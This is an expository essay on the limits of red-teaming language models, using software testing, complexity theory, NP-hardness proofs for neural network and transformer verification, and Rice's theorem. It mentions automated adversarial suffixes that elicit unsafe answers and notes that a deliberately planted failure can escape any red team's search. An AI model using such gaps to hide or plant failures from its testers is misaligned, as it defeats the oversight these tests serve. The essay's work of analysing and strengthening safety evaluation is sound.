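# What complexity theory and software testing say about the limits of red-teaming language models

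## What it would mean to test a language model exhaustively

Red-teaming, also called adversarial testing, is a search for inputs that make a language model do something it should not do. People and programs, including other language models, carry out the search. Developers fix the failures they find and then cite the exercise when they tell regulators and customers that the model is safe. Could such a search ever be exhaustive, so that finding no failures would prove there were none? Software testers have argued over a version of this question since the 1960s. Computational complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much work problems require, provides some of the answers.

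### Tokens, probabilities and sampled replies

A language model works on tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Software around the model then draws a token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies. An unwanted output's elicitation probability is the chance that a given prompt produces it.

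Random sampling complicates the idea of an exhaustive test. The softmax function gives every token a positive probability, so in theory any reply can follow any prompt. The claim "no prompt can produce a forbidden reply" is therefore false of any model that samples from the full distribution. Hardware rounding and the common practice of discarding unlikely tokens before sampling rule out many replies, but haphazardly. A useful version of the claim either fixes the sampling, for instance by always taking the likeliest token, so that each prompt has exactly one reply, or counts a prompt as a failure only when its probability of eliciting a forbidden reply exceeds a stated threshold. Fixing the sampling makes testing easier, because otherwise someone who tries each prompt once will almost certainly miss a forbidden reply that comes up once in a million runs.

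### What red-teamers do, and what a clean result supports

A US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The wording was broad. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and found no agreement on scope, method or what counts as success. Some teams were handpicked experts, some were crowd workers or visitors to a live event, and some were language models set to attack a language model.

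The groups also had different access to the model. The crowds had black-box access, so they could only send prompts and read replies. Most of the experts had the same access, though some received versions of the model without its safety guardrails. Teams that use a language model as the attacker usually need white-box access, which also lets them see the target model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activations.

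Testing a language model exhaustively requires a specification of which outputs are forbidden for which inputs, and a grader, either a person or a program, to decide whether an output breaks it. Software testers call the grader a test oracle. Graders make mistakes, which makes every count of failures less reliable. In practice the specification is often vague. Feffer and colleagues found that broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones.

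When red-teaming finds failures, developers typically retrain the model on the prompts that caused them, and may repeat this cycle several times. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) doubt that completing the cycle justifies the safety claims companies base on it. They borrow an argument from the philosophy of software. The possible paths through even a simple program multiply exponentially, so testers see only a sample of them, and any claim about overall reliability is a prediction that depends on an assumption about where the undiscovered errors are. This objection is sound against a promise that a model will always behave well. It is weaker against more modest claims, and much of the dispute over red-teaming arises because people defend a modest claim but their listeners understand it as a much stronger one.

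### Four claims a test might support

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot's specification forbids any reply that tells an adult to take more than four grams of paracetamol in a day. The pharmacy tests the chatbot, sees no forbidden reply, and wants to announce the result.

The result of an exhaustive test might be a *universal claim* that no possible input makes the model break the specification. The claim covers every message in every language, including misspellings, role-play and strings of nonsense.

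A *bounded claim* says that no input in a stated, limited set makes the model break the specification. The pharmacy could take one question, "How much paracetamol may a person of this age and weight take in a day?", and fill in every age from 18 to 100 and every whole number of kilograms from 40 to 150. That makes 9,213 questions. With the sampling fixed, a tester can run them all. If the model passes every one and the grader is right about each reply, the claim is true, but only for that wording of the question.

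A *rate claim* is a claim that inputs drawn from a stated distribution break the specification with probability below a stated number. The pharmacy might claim that, among messages like those customers sent last year, fewer than one in 100,000 gets a forbidden reply. At a million messages a month, that still allows nearly ten forbidden replies. The claim also gives little assurance against someone who chooses messages deliberately, because a peculiar phrase that works every time barely affects the rate if no ordinary customer would type it.

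Last, the pharmacy could report only that ten pharmacists, each with a working week and the ordinary chat window, tried to obtain a forbidden reply and failed. This is a *search claim*, meaning that a stated kind of attacker with a stated budget did not find a failure. It is the easiest of the four claims to establish, since an honest record of the exercise is enough. The reader has to judge how closely the ten pharmacists resemble the people who will attack the chatbot later.

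The universal claim implies each of the others, and none of the others implies it.

### Counting the prompts

Testers cannot verify a claim about every prompt by trying them all, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ prompts of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of a longish sentence. A machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang, roughly $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds ago, would have run about $4 \times 10^{26}$ tests by now. It would have finished the five-token prompts after some 300 million years, but the six-token prompts would take more than two thousand times the present age of the universe.

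Most of those prompts are gibberish, but even without them there would be too many to test. If only 100 tokens could sensibly follow at each point, $10^{40}$ prompts would remain. Leaving out the gibberish could also miss unsafe behavior. Spelda and Stritecky describe an automated method for finding suffixes that make a model give unsafe answers to requests it would normally refuse.

Edsger Dijkstra made the same kind of calculation about hardware in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His university had bought a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. Trying all $2^{54}$ pairs of factors, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", a sentence testers have quoted ever since. It also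 appears in *Structured programming*, a shorter working document from August 1969, where he concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

The remark concerns the universal claim. It also applies to a bounded claim when the set is too large to test in full, which depends on the hardware. At a billion tests a second, testing Dijkstra's multiplier would take about seven months. The remark does not apply when the set is small. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that handles dates, which someone could test on every date within 10,000 years of today. A computer could easily run those roughly seven million cases, and passing them all would prove the bounded claim. The remark does not apply to rate claims or search claims, because neither asserts that bugs are absent.

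### Why the count settles little

Sorting routines also have far too many possible inputs to try them all. Java sorts large arrays of numbers with an algorithm called dual-pivot quicksort, which takes over from a simpler method once an array has 47 entries. If the entries are 32-bit integers, an array of that length can have $2^{1504}$ different contents, or more than $10^{452}$, which far exceeds the $10^{100}$ prompts. Yet Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues proved in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* that the routine sorts every array correctly.

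The team proved the sorting routine correct by reasoning about the code instead of running it. The main tool for loops is the invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and remains true after each pass. Proving both facts shows that the statement holds after any number of passes, and so for arrays of any length. The team rearranged the code somewhat without changing what it computes, then proved separately that the result is in order, that it contains the same numbers as the original array, and that no calculation overflows. The routine had no bug, but an invariant that its programmers had written in a comment was false.

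De Gouw and de Boer had earlier tried to prove that TimSort, another sorting routine, was correct, but they could not complete the proof because the routine was broken. By their account, the software containing it ran on billions of devices.

Verification means proving a universal or bounded claim by analysing the system rather than running examples. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a faulty model and *complete* if it never fails to approve a correct one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. The same terms apply to a company that approves a model whenever its red team finds no failures. With a perfect grader, this procedure is complete, because a model without failures will always pass. It is not sound, because the red team can miss failures, as Dijkstra's remark implies.

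Verification now extends well beyond sorting. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had produced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover only specified entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a modelled computing environment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

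So the size of the input set is not the obstacle. These proofs had two other advantages. One was a specification that fits into a few lines of logic, which Beckert and colleagues call a neat property of sorting and not the normal case. The pharmacy's rule looks exact, but a grader still has to work out that "two tablets every three hours" breaks it, and a rule against "harmful advice" is far harder to check.

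The other advantage was structure. Dijkstra considered a program made of $N$ if-statements in a row. There are $2^N$ routes through it, and following each one takes $N \cdot 2^N$ steps of reasoning. Someone who first establishes what each if-statement achieves, whichever branch it takes, needs only $3N$ steps. For $N = 100$, that is 300 steps instead of about $10^{32}$. The saving depends on seeing inside the program and finding parts that can be summarised. A developer can see every weight of a language model, but the weights do not come out of training divided into parts with stated functions.

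### P, NP, NP-hardness and undecidability

Complexity theory addresses whether a clever method could still replace brute enumeration. It classifies problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Sorting, for example, is in P. Exponential growth is much faster. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

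NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a solution that can be checked quickly, even if finding it is hard. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. There are $2^n$ assignments, but checking one takes a single pass down the list. Red-teaming has a similar asymmetry. Given a fast grader and fixed sampling, one run confirms that a prompt breaks the specification, but there is no known way, in general, to confirm as briefly that no such prompt exists.

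Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether the two classes are equal has been an open question since 1971 (Maier 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*), and most researchers believe they differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was 96 per cent confident that they differ as of 24 November 2026 (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumours but no published solution (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

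A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. An NP-hard problem therefore has no fast method that works in every case unless P equals NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of a whole family of problems, so a particular case, or even most of the cases that arise in practice, may be easy.

Some theorems rest on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs a number of steps exponential in $n$. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted it by giving a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and OpenAI announced a refutation of its own. NP-hardness results still hold because they don't depend on the hypothesis. Practice did not change either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that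 OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Undecidability is a different and more absolute barrier. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every case, however long it runs. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no. When D runs on its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This argument applies only to problems with infinitely many cases. A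 problem with a fixed, finite list of cases is always decidable, because a program could in principle work through the list. Testing the $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens is therefore a decidable problem.

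## Proofs that checking a fixed neural network is hard

Checking a neural network is a decidable problem, but in the worst case it can take impractically long, unless P equals NP. Computer scientists have proved this for networks whose weights are fixed and visible to the checker, so the difficulty does not come from limited access. The proofs convert logic puzzles into networks. A fast method for checking every network would therefore also solve puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

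### The reachability problem

A neural network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers.

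Suppose the pharmacy trains a small network of this kind to take a customer's age and weight and return a daily dose of paracetamol in grams. The allowed inputs are ages from 18 to 100 and weights from 40 to 150 kilograms, and any output above 4 is forbidden. The inputs can now be any real numbers in those ranges, such as 71.38 kilograms, so no tester can try them all. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output.

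This is a case of the reachability problem, which takes a network $N$, a list of linear inequalities $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ that describes the allowed inputs, and another list $\varphi_{\text{out}}$ that describes the forbidden outputs. The answer is "yes" if some input $x$ satisfies $\varphi_{\text{in}}$ while $N(x)$ satisfies $\varphi_{\text{out}}$. A "yes" means the network has a failure, and a "no" establishes the bounded claim that no allowed input produces a forbidden output.

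In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues gave a proof that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found and fixed gaps in both halves of the proof, that the problem is NP-hard and that it belongs to NP.

One gap concerned membership in NP, which requires solutions that can be checked quickly. A failing input is the natural solution, since one run of the network confirms it. But the input is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that a network with failures always has a failing input that can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list that records whether each ReLU is active (it passes its number on) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once the list is fixed, each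 ReLU is described by a linear equation and an inequality, so the whole question becomes a linear program, a system of linear constraints that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

The same reasoning closes the original gap. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that if a network has a failing input, it has one whose written length is at most polynomial in the size of the network and its specification. A red team that finds a failure in such a network can therefore always report a short one.

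The argument also shows that a verifier can get the right answer by solving one linear program for each possible list. A network with $k$ ReLUs has $2^k$ possible lists, so 7 ReLUs require 128 linear programs and 300 require about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed bound, the method runs in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

### Turning a formula into a network

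To prove that reachability is NP-hard, one needs a quick procedure that converts any 3-SAT formula into a network, such that the network has a failing input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Complexity theorists call this a reduction. It is easiest to follow on a very small formula with two variables, $A$ and $B$:

$$(A \lor B \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor B \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor \lnot B)$$

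The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ stand for "or", "and" and "not". Each bracketed expression is a clause, and 3-SAT allows a clause to repeat a variable. The first two clauses force $B$ to be true whatever $A$ is, and the last clause then forces $A$ to be false. So exactly one assignment satisfies the formula.

The network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. "Not $A$" becomes $1 - a$. For each clause the network adds up the three values in the brackets, giving a sum $S$, and computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - S)$. If at least one of the three is true, $S$ is 1 or more, the ReLU outputs zero and the clause scores 1. If all three are false, the clause scores 0. Written out for this formula, the scores are:

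$$c_1 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - 2b)$$
$$c_2 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 2b)$$
$$c_3 = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 2b - 2)$$

The network outputs the sum $y = c_1 + c_2 + c_3$. If $a$ and $b$ are each exactly 0 or 1, then $y = 3$ means the assignment satisfies all three clauses.

The inputs might not be exactly 0 or 1, however. At $a = b = \tfrac12$ every clause scores 1 and $y$ is 3, although "half true" is not an assignment. The input conditions cannot exclude such points, because a linear inequality that holds at 0 and at 1 also holds everywhere in between. The network therefore needs an extra part for each input:

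$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

This is the distance from $x$ to $\tfrac12$, and it equals $\tfrac12$ only when $x$ is 0 or 1. The specification now forbids the output in which $y = 3$ and $g(a) = g(b) = \tfrac12$.

| $a$ | $b$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $y$ | $g(a)$ | $g(b)$ | Forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ | ½ | no |
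| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | ½ | ½ | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ½ | ½ | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | ½ | ½ | no |
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | no |

The only failing input is $a = 0$, $b = 1$, which is the satisfying assignment. The same construction turns any formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network with $m + 2n$ ReLUs, seven in this case. A computer can write the network down about as fast as it can read the formula, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would give a fast method for 3-SAT, and therefore for every problem in NP.

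The other gap in the 2017 proof was in the part meant to force inputs to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues allowed a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and required $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon - x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + \varepsilon - 1)$ to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They expected this to hold only when $x$ was close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange pointed out that it holds for every $x$ from 0 to 1. Setting all inputs to $\tfrac12$ then makes every clause of every formula score 1, so even a self-contradictory formula would produce a network with a failing input. Katz and colleagues repaired this part in a longer version of their paper, in a slightly different way.

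### Simpler networks and rougher answers

Even simple networks can be hard to check. The network above has only one hidden layer, and its outputs can be combined into one, $y + g(a) + g(b)$. For inputs between 0 and 1, $y$ is never more than 3 and $g$ is never more than $\tfrac12$, so the sum reaches 4 only when all three terms are at their maximum. Forbidding an output of 4 therefore has the same effect as the three separate conditions. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also proved that it stays NP-hard when the weights and biases may take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. They note that networks in practical use easily meet these requirements.

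Narrow networks can also be hard to check. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is NP-complete even with at most four neurons in each layer, as long as the network can have many layers.

Even approximating the highest output that any allowed input can produce is hard in general. A network can output the sum of the clause scores minus a penalty of $3m$ times each input's distance from the nearer of 0 and 1, computing that distance as $\tfrac12 - g(x)$. Moving an input to the nearer end changes the clause scores by at most $3m$ times that distance in total and removes a penalty of $3m$ times that distance, so the move never lowers the output. The highest output therefore occurs where every input is 0 or 1, and it equals the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

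The highest output is $m$ if the formula is satisfiable and at most $m - 1$ if it is not, so an estimate that is off by less than one half is enough to determine which case holds. Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 widens the gap to at least 1,000, so allowing a larger fixed error does not make the problem easier.

Allowing a percentage error only helps if the percentage is large. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which only slightly more than seven-eighths of the clauses can be true at once. For these networks, that means distinguishing a highest output of 8,000 from one just above 7,000.

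Language models mostly use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and Swish, instead of ReLU. Checking such networks exactly may be even harder. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied sigmoid and tanh, smooth functions built from the exponential function $e^x$. They proved that an algorithm that always answers correctly for networks with these functions exists if and only if one exists for a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski's problem concerns statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and $e^x$, and it had been open since the 1950s when they wrote.

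Tarski's problem does not arise on real computers, because they store numbers with limited precision. A network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the question is decidable. Tolerating a small error also brings verification back within NP. Bournez and colleagues considered a verifier that must answer "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within a distance $\delta$ of the forbidden region and "no" if none brings it within $2\delta$, and may answer either way in between. For GELU, Swish, tanh and many other activation functions, this version is still NP-complete at a width of six neurons.

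### Transformers and networks that run repeatedly

The networks so far take a list of numbers and run once. A language model is a transformer, which has layers like the ones above that process each position in the prompt separately. Between these layers, attention lets each position collect a weighted average of numbers computed at other positions, with the weights set by a softmax. The 3-SAT construction is simpler in one respect, because the inputs are tokens and don't have to be forced to be 0 or 1.

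Let the prompt have exactly $n$ tokens. The token at position $i$ sets $x_i$ to 1 (true) if it is "yes" and to 0 (false) otherwise. The transformer then evaluates the formula as follows.

1. At each position, a layer of ReLUs fills a row of $n$ slots. Slot $j$ at position $i$ holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + p_{ij} - 1)$, where $p_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Transformers receive information about each token's position, so $p_{ij}$ is available. The result is $x_i$ in slot $i$ and zero in every other slot.
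2. Attention gives all positions equal weight. The last position receives the average of the rows, which is $x_j/n$ in each slot $j$.
3. Another layer at the last position multiplies these numbers by $n$, computes the clause scores as before and adds them to give $y$.
4. The forbidden token gets the score $y - m + \tfrac12$. One harmless token gets the score 0, and all the others get negative scores.

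If the software always picks the most likely token, the model outputs the forbidden token when $y = m$ and the harmless one otherwise. A prompt therefore elicits the forbidden token exactly when it encodes a satisfying assignment, so deciding whether any prompt of a given length elicits a forbidden token is NP-hard for transformers.

This version of the argument assumes ordinary softmax attention, with numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the formula's size. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most deployed models. It also fixes the prompt length, which keeps the problem in NP because one run of the model is enough to check a proposed prompt. Attention only gathers the tokens in one place, and the ReLUs make checking hard.

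To write a whole reply, a language model runs once for each token, and every run depends on the tokens chosen before it. Bournez and colleagues examined the effect of repeated runs in a much simpler setting. Their network has four inputs, four outputs and no attention, and each output becomes the next input:

$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$$

They ask whether any allowed starting point leads into a forbidden region within $T$ steps. The arithmetic is exact.

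The difficulty depends on how large $T$ can be relative to the description of the problem. If $T$ is written in unary, as $T$ tally marks, a long run needs an equally long description, and the problem is NP-complete. If $T$ is written in binary, 40 digits are enough to specify a limit of a trillion steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, because such a network can simulate any computer program.

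Bournez and colleagues faced a problem similar to the "half true" inputs. Their network stores a program's memory as numbers whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3, but the allowed starting points fill a solid box, and most points in the box have other digits. No ReLU network can turn every point into a valid encoding without mapping them all to the same one, so they had the network detect invalid points instead. One of the network's four numbers starts at zero, rises as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls.

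Unlike the NP-completeness results, the NEXP result rules out a fast method without assuming that P differs from NP. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time method, and NEXP-complete problems are at least as hard as those. But the result applies only when runs can be exponentially longer than their description. Developers cap the length of a language model's replies, and anyone who can run the model can check a proposed failure by generating the reply, so the NP-complete case is the better comparison for a deployed chatbot with fixed sampling.

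### What the proofs rest on

The NP-hardness results rule out a fast general verifier only if P differs from NP, which was still unproved on 3 December 2026. That day, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he is convinced P and NP differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson would not guess whether a proof will take a day or a year.

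One reason to believe that P and NP differ is that many people have looked for a fast method for 3-SAT and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes this as worth noting but not mathematical evidence. The post puts more weight on how much would follow if P and NP were equal, since a fast method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

The autumn of 2026 showed that beliefs of this kind can be wrong. Many researchers had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted in October. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for $n$ variables and $m$ clauses:

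$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{\,O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent is $n$ multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, which the hypothesis ruled out. The factor shrinks very slowly. For $n = 2^{100}$, it is about 0.66, using logarithms to base 2 and leaving out the constant hidden by the $O(\cdot)$ notation.

The refutation has support beyond one long machine-made argument. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core of the refutation's algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that the proof has been formalised in the proof checker Lean. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

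The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis removes the proof of a stronger claim about verifying neural networks. The conversion above turns a formula into a network with only $m + 2n$ ReLUs, so the hypothesis implied that verification takes time exponential in the size of the network. As Szeider observed, every lower bound that assumes the hypothesis now has a false premise. Such a bound could still be true, but this argument no longer proves it. It remains the case that no polynomial-time verifier exists for all ReLU networks unless P equals NP.

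The new algorithm does not make verification faster, either. Using it would require first converting a network into a formula, and such conversions can add a great many variables. Computational Complexity makes this point about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through $n$ cities. The best algorithm for that problem still takes roughly $2^n$ steps, because converting it to 3-SAT adds too many variables for that route to be faster.

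A result from 23 November points the other way. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P differs from NP. The proofs concern the permanent of an $n \times n$ table of numbers. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the products over all possible choices. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the products, and there are fast methods for it. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic proved that any procedure for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

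$$2^{\,\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)}$$

operations, where $\Omega$ again hides a constant. That is more than any fixed power of $n$. Aaronson gives the exponent in OpenAI's proof as 5/4 instead of 4/3, and the best known method takes about $2^n$ operations.

This does not prove that P differs from NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. Computational Complexity gives an example of how much that can matter. Deciding whether a simple logic circuit can ever output "true" is NP-complete, but the closest algebraic question, whether a circuit of additions and multiplications computes anything other than zero, can be answered quickly by plugging in random numbers. Aaronson's confidence that P differs from NP fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the October refutation, then rose to 96 after the November proofs. These changes are small, and the case for treating verification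 as hard in the worst case is about as good as it was a year earlier.

### From the worst case to the model in hand

Complexity theory cannot classify a single chatbot as hard to check, so these theorems would be a weak excuse for a company whose red team missed a failure in its chatbot. The theorems concern methods that must work for every network. For one network and one specification, the correct answer is just "yes" or "no", and a program that prints that answer solves the problem instantly, even if nobody knows which answer is correct.

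The proofs also do not show that training produces hard networks, because the hard cases come from formulas that someone has deliberately converted into networks. Experience with 3-SAT suggests that the usual case can be much easier than the worst case. Engineers routinely solve large formulas with conflict-driven clause learning, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that the new theoretical algorithms will never beat it. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that even if P differs from NP, such programs and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

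Formulas from engineering often have regularities that a solver can exploit. Language models might have some too, but that needs separate evidence. Sälzer and Lange report that all known exact methods for reachability scale poorly to networks of the size people use in practice.

Finding a failure can be easy even when proving that none exists is hard. A formula with 100 variables can be converted into the transformer described above. If a quarter of all assignments satisfy the formula, a tester who picks assignments at random will need about four tries on average. If exactly one does, the tester should expect to need around $10^{30}$. If none does, random trials cannot show this, so a proof that the formula is contradictory is needed, and it may be very long. Every contradictory formula would have a short proof only if NP were equal to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer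 has a proof that can be checked quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

Ordinary neural networks often resemble the easy case, in which failures are common. Isac and colleagues note that most are susceptible to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but make the network misclassify it. NP-hardness explains why a company cannot expect a general tool that will certify any model once its red team stops finding failures, but it does not explain why a red team found none when failures are this common.

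The same theorems apply to attackers. If the only failing prompt is as hard to find as the solution to a difficult formula, an attacker who searches from scratch faces the same problem as the red team. This should not reassure the company much, because it does not know whether its chatbot's failures are that hard to find, and someone who planted a failure would not have to search for it.

If P differs from NP, NP-hardness rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every network. A useful verifier can still be sound and fast if it sometimes fails to approve a correct model. Developers can also choose networks that are easier to check, such as those with few ReLUs, which can be checked in polynomial time. Bournez and colleagues suggest restricting a network's weights or its behavior over repeated runs, because making the network narrower does not help.

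All of this assumes that the specification is written as inequalities. Some specifications for a language model can be written this way. "The first token of the reply is not 'Sure'" means that some other token has a higher score, and comparing two scores is a linear inequality. The pharmacy's rule about paracetamol cannot be written this way, because no simple inequality on token scores separates safe medical advice from dangerous advice. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a network that recognises animals. Proving the network correct would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write one would probably not need the network. Other properties are easier to define, such as robustness, which requires that small changes to a picture do not change its classification.

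One way around this is to add a second neural network that grades replies. The language model and the grader together form one larger network whose only output is the grader's score, and "the score is above one half" is a linear inequality. Verification is then well defined again, at least for replies of limited length and with fixed sampling. But a proof would show only that no allowed prompt produces a reply the grader marks as forbidden. If the grader doesn't recognise "two tablets every three hours" as an overdose, the chatbot can give that advice and still pass verification.

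## Undecidability proofs and whether they reach deployed models

No verifier can decide every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs, whereas a verifier for ReLU networks may be slow but eventually finishes. But a problem can be undecidable only if it has infinitely many cases, and a deployed language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Whether undecidability matters for such a model therefore depends on what else the model is connected to.

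### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice published a proof that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states, which a computer can check directly.

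The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker R could always correctly determine whether a chatbot program would ever break the pharmacy's paracetamol rule. For any program M and input w, we can write a chatbot that ignores what the customer types, silently runs M on w, and then replies "take ten grams". If M halts on w, the chatbot gives forbidden advice. If M runs forever, the chatbot never replies, so it never breaks the rule. R's output would therefore reveal whether M halts on w, which no program can always determine, so R cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property if, once M halts, the new program imitates one that differs from a permanently silent program in that property.

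It is easier to show that a program is unsafe than to show that it is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers the rule that a program must never open a safe. Anyone who runs a program that breaks this rule will see it happen if they wait long enough, but no procedure can confirm every program that obeys it. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. It was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, and nobody has found such a number below $4 \times 10^{18}$. The program will pass any test that anyone has time to run, but certifying it would require a proof of the conjecture.

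For some rules, testers cannot even confirm every failure. Suppose a program reads one of two secret memos and must publish the same report either way. A tester runs it on both memos, and one run publishes a line while the other has published nothing so far. The program has leaked which memo it read if the second run never publishes anything, but there may be no leak if that run is only slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no general procedure can confirm every leak, and that none can confirm every program that keeps the secret.

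### Finite test sets

Software testers reached similar conclusions. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart called a set of test inputs ideal if passing on all of them implies that the program is correct on every input. To find ideal sets, they studied criteria for choosing test inputs. A criterion is reliable if the program either passes all the test sets it allows or fails all of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has a bug, at least one allowed test set exposes it. If a criterion is both, passing a single allowed test set proves the program correct, because a program with a bug would fail one allowed set and therefore all of them.

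It is hard to show that a criterion is both reliable and valid. Every criterion has both properties if the program is correct, but if the program is faulty, a criterion has them only when every test set it allows contains a failing input. To know that a criterion is reliable and valid, a tester must therefore already know that the program is correct or know something about where its bugs are.

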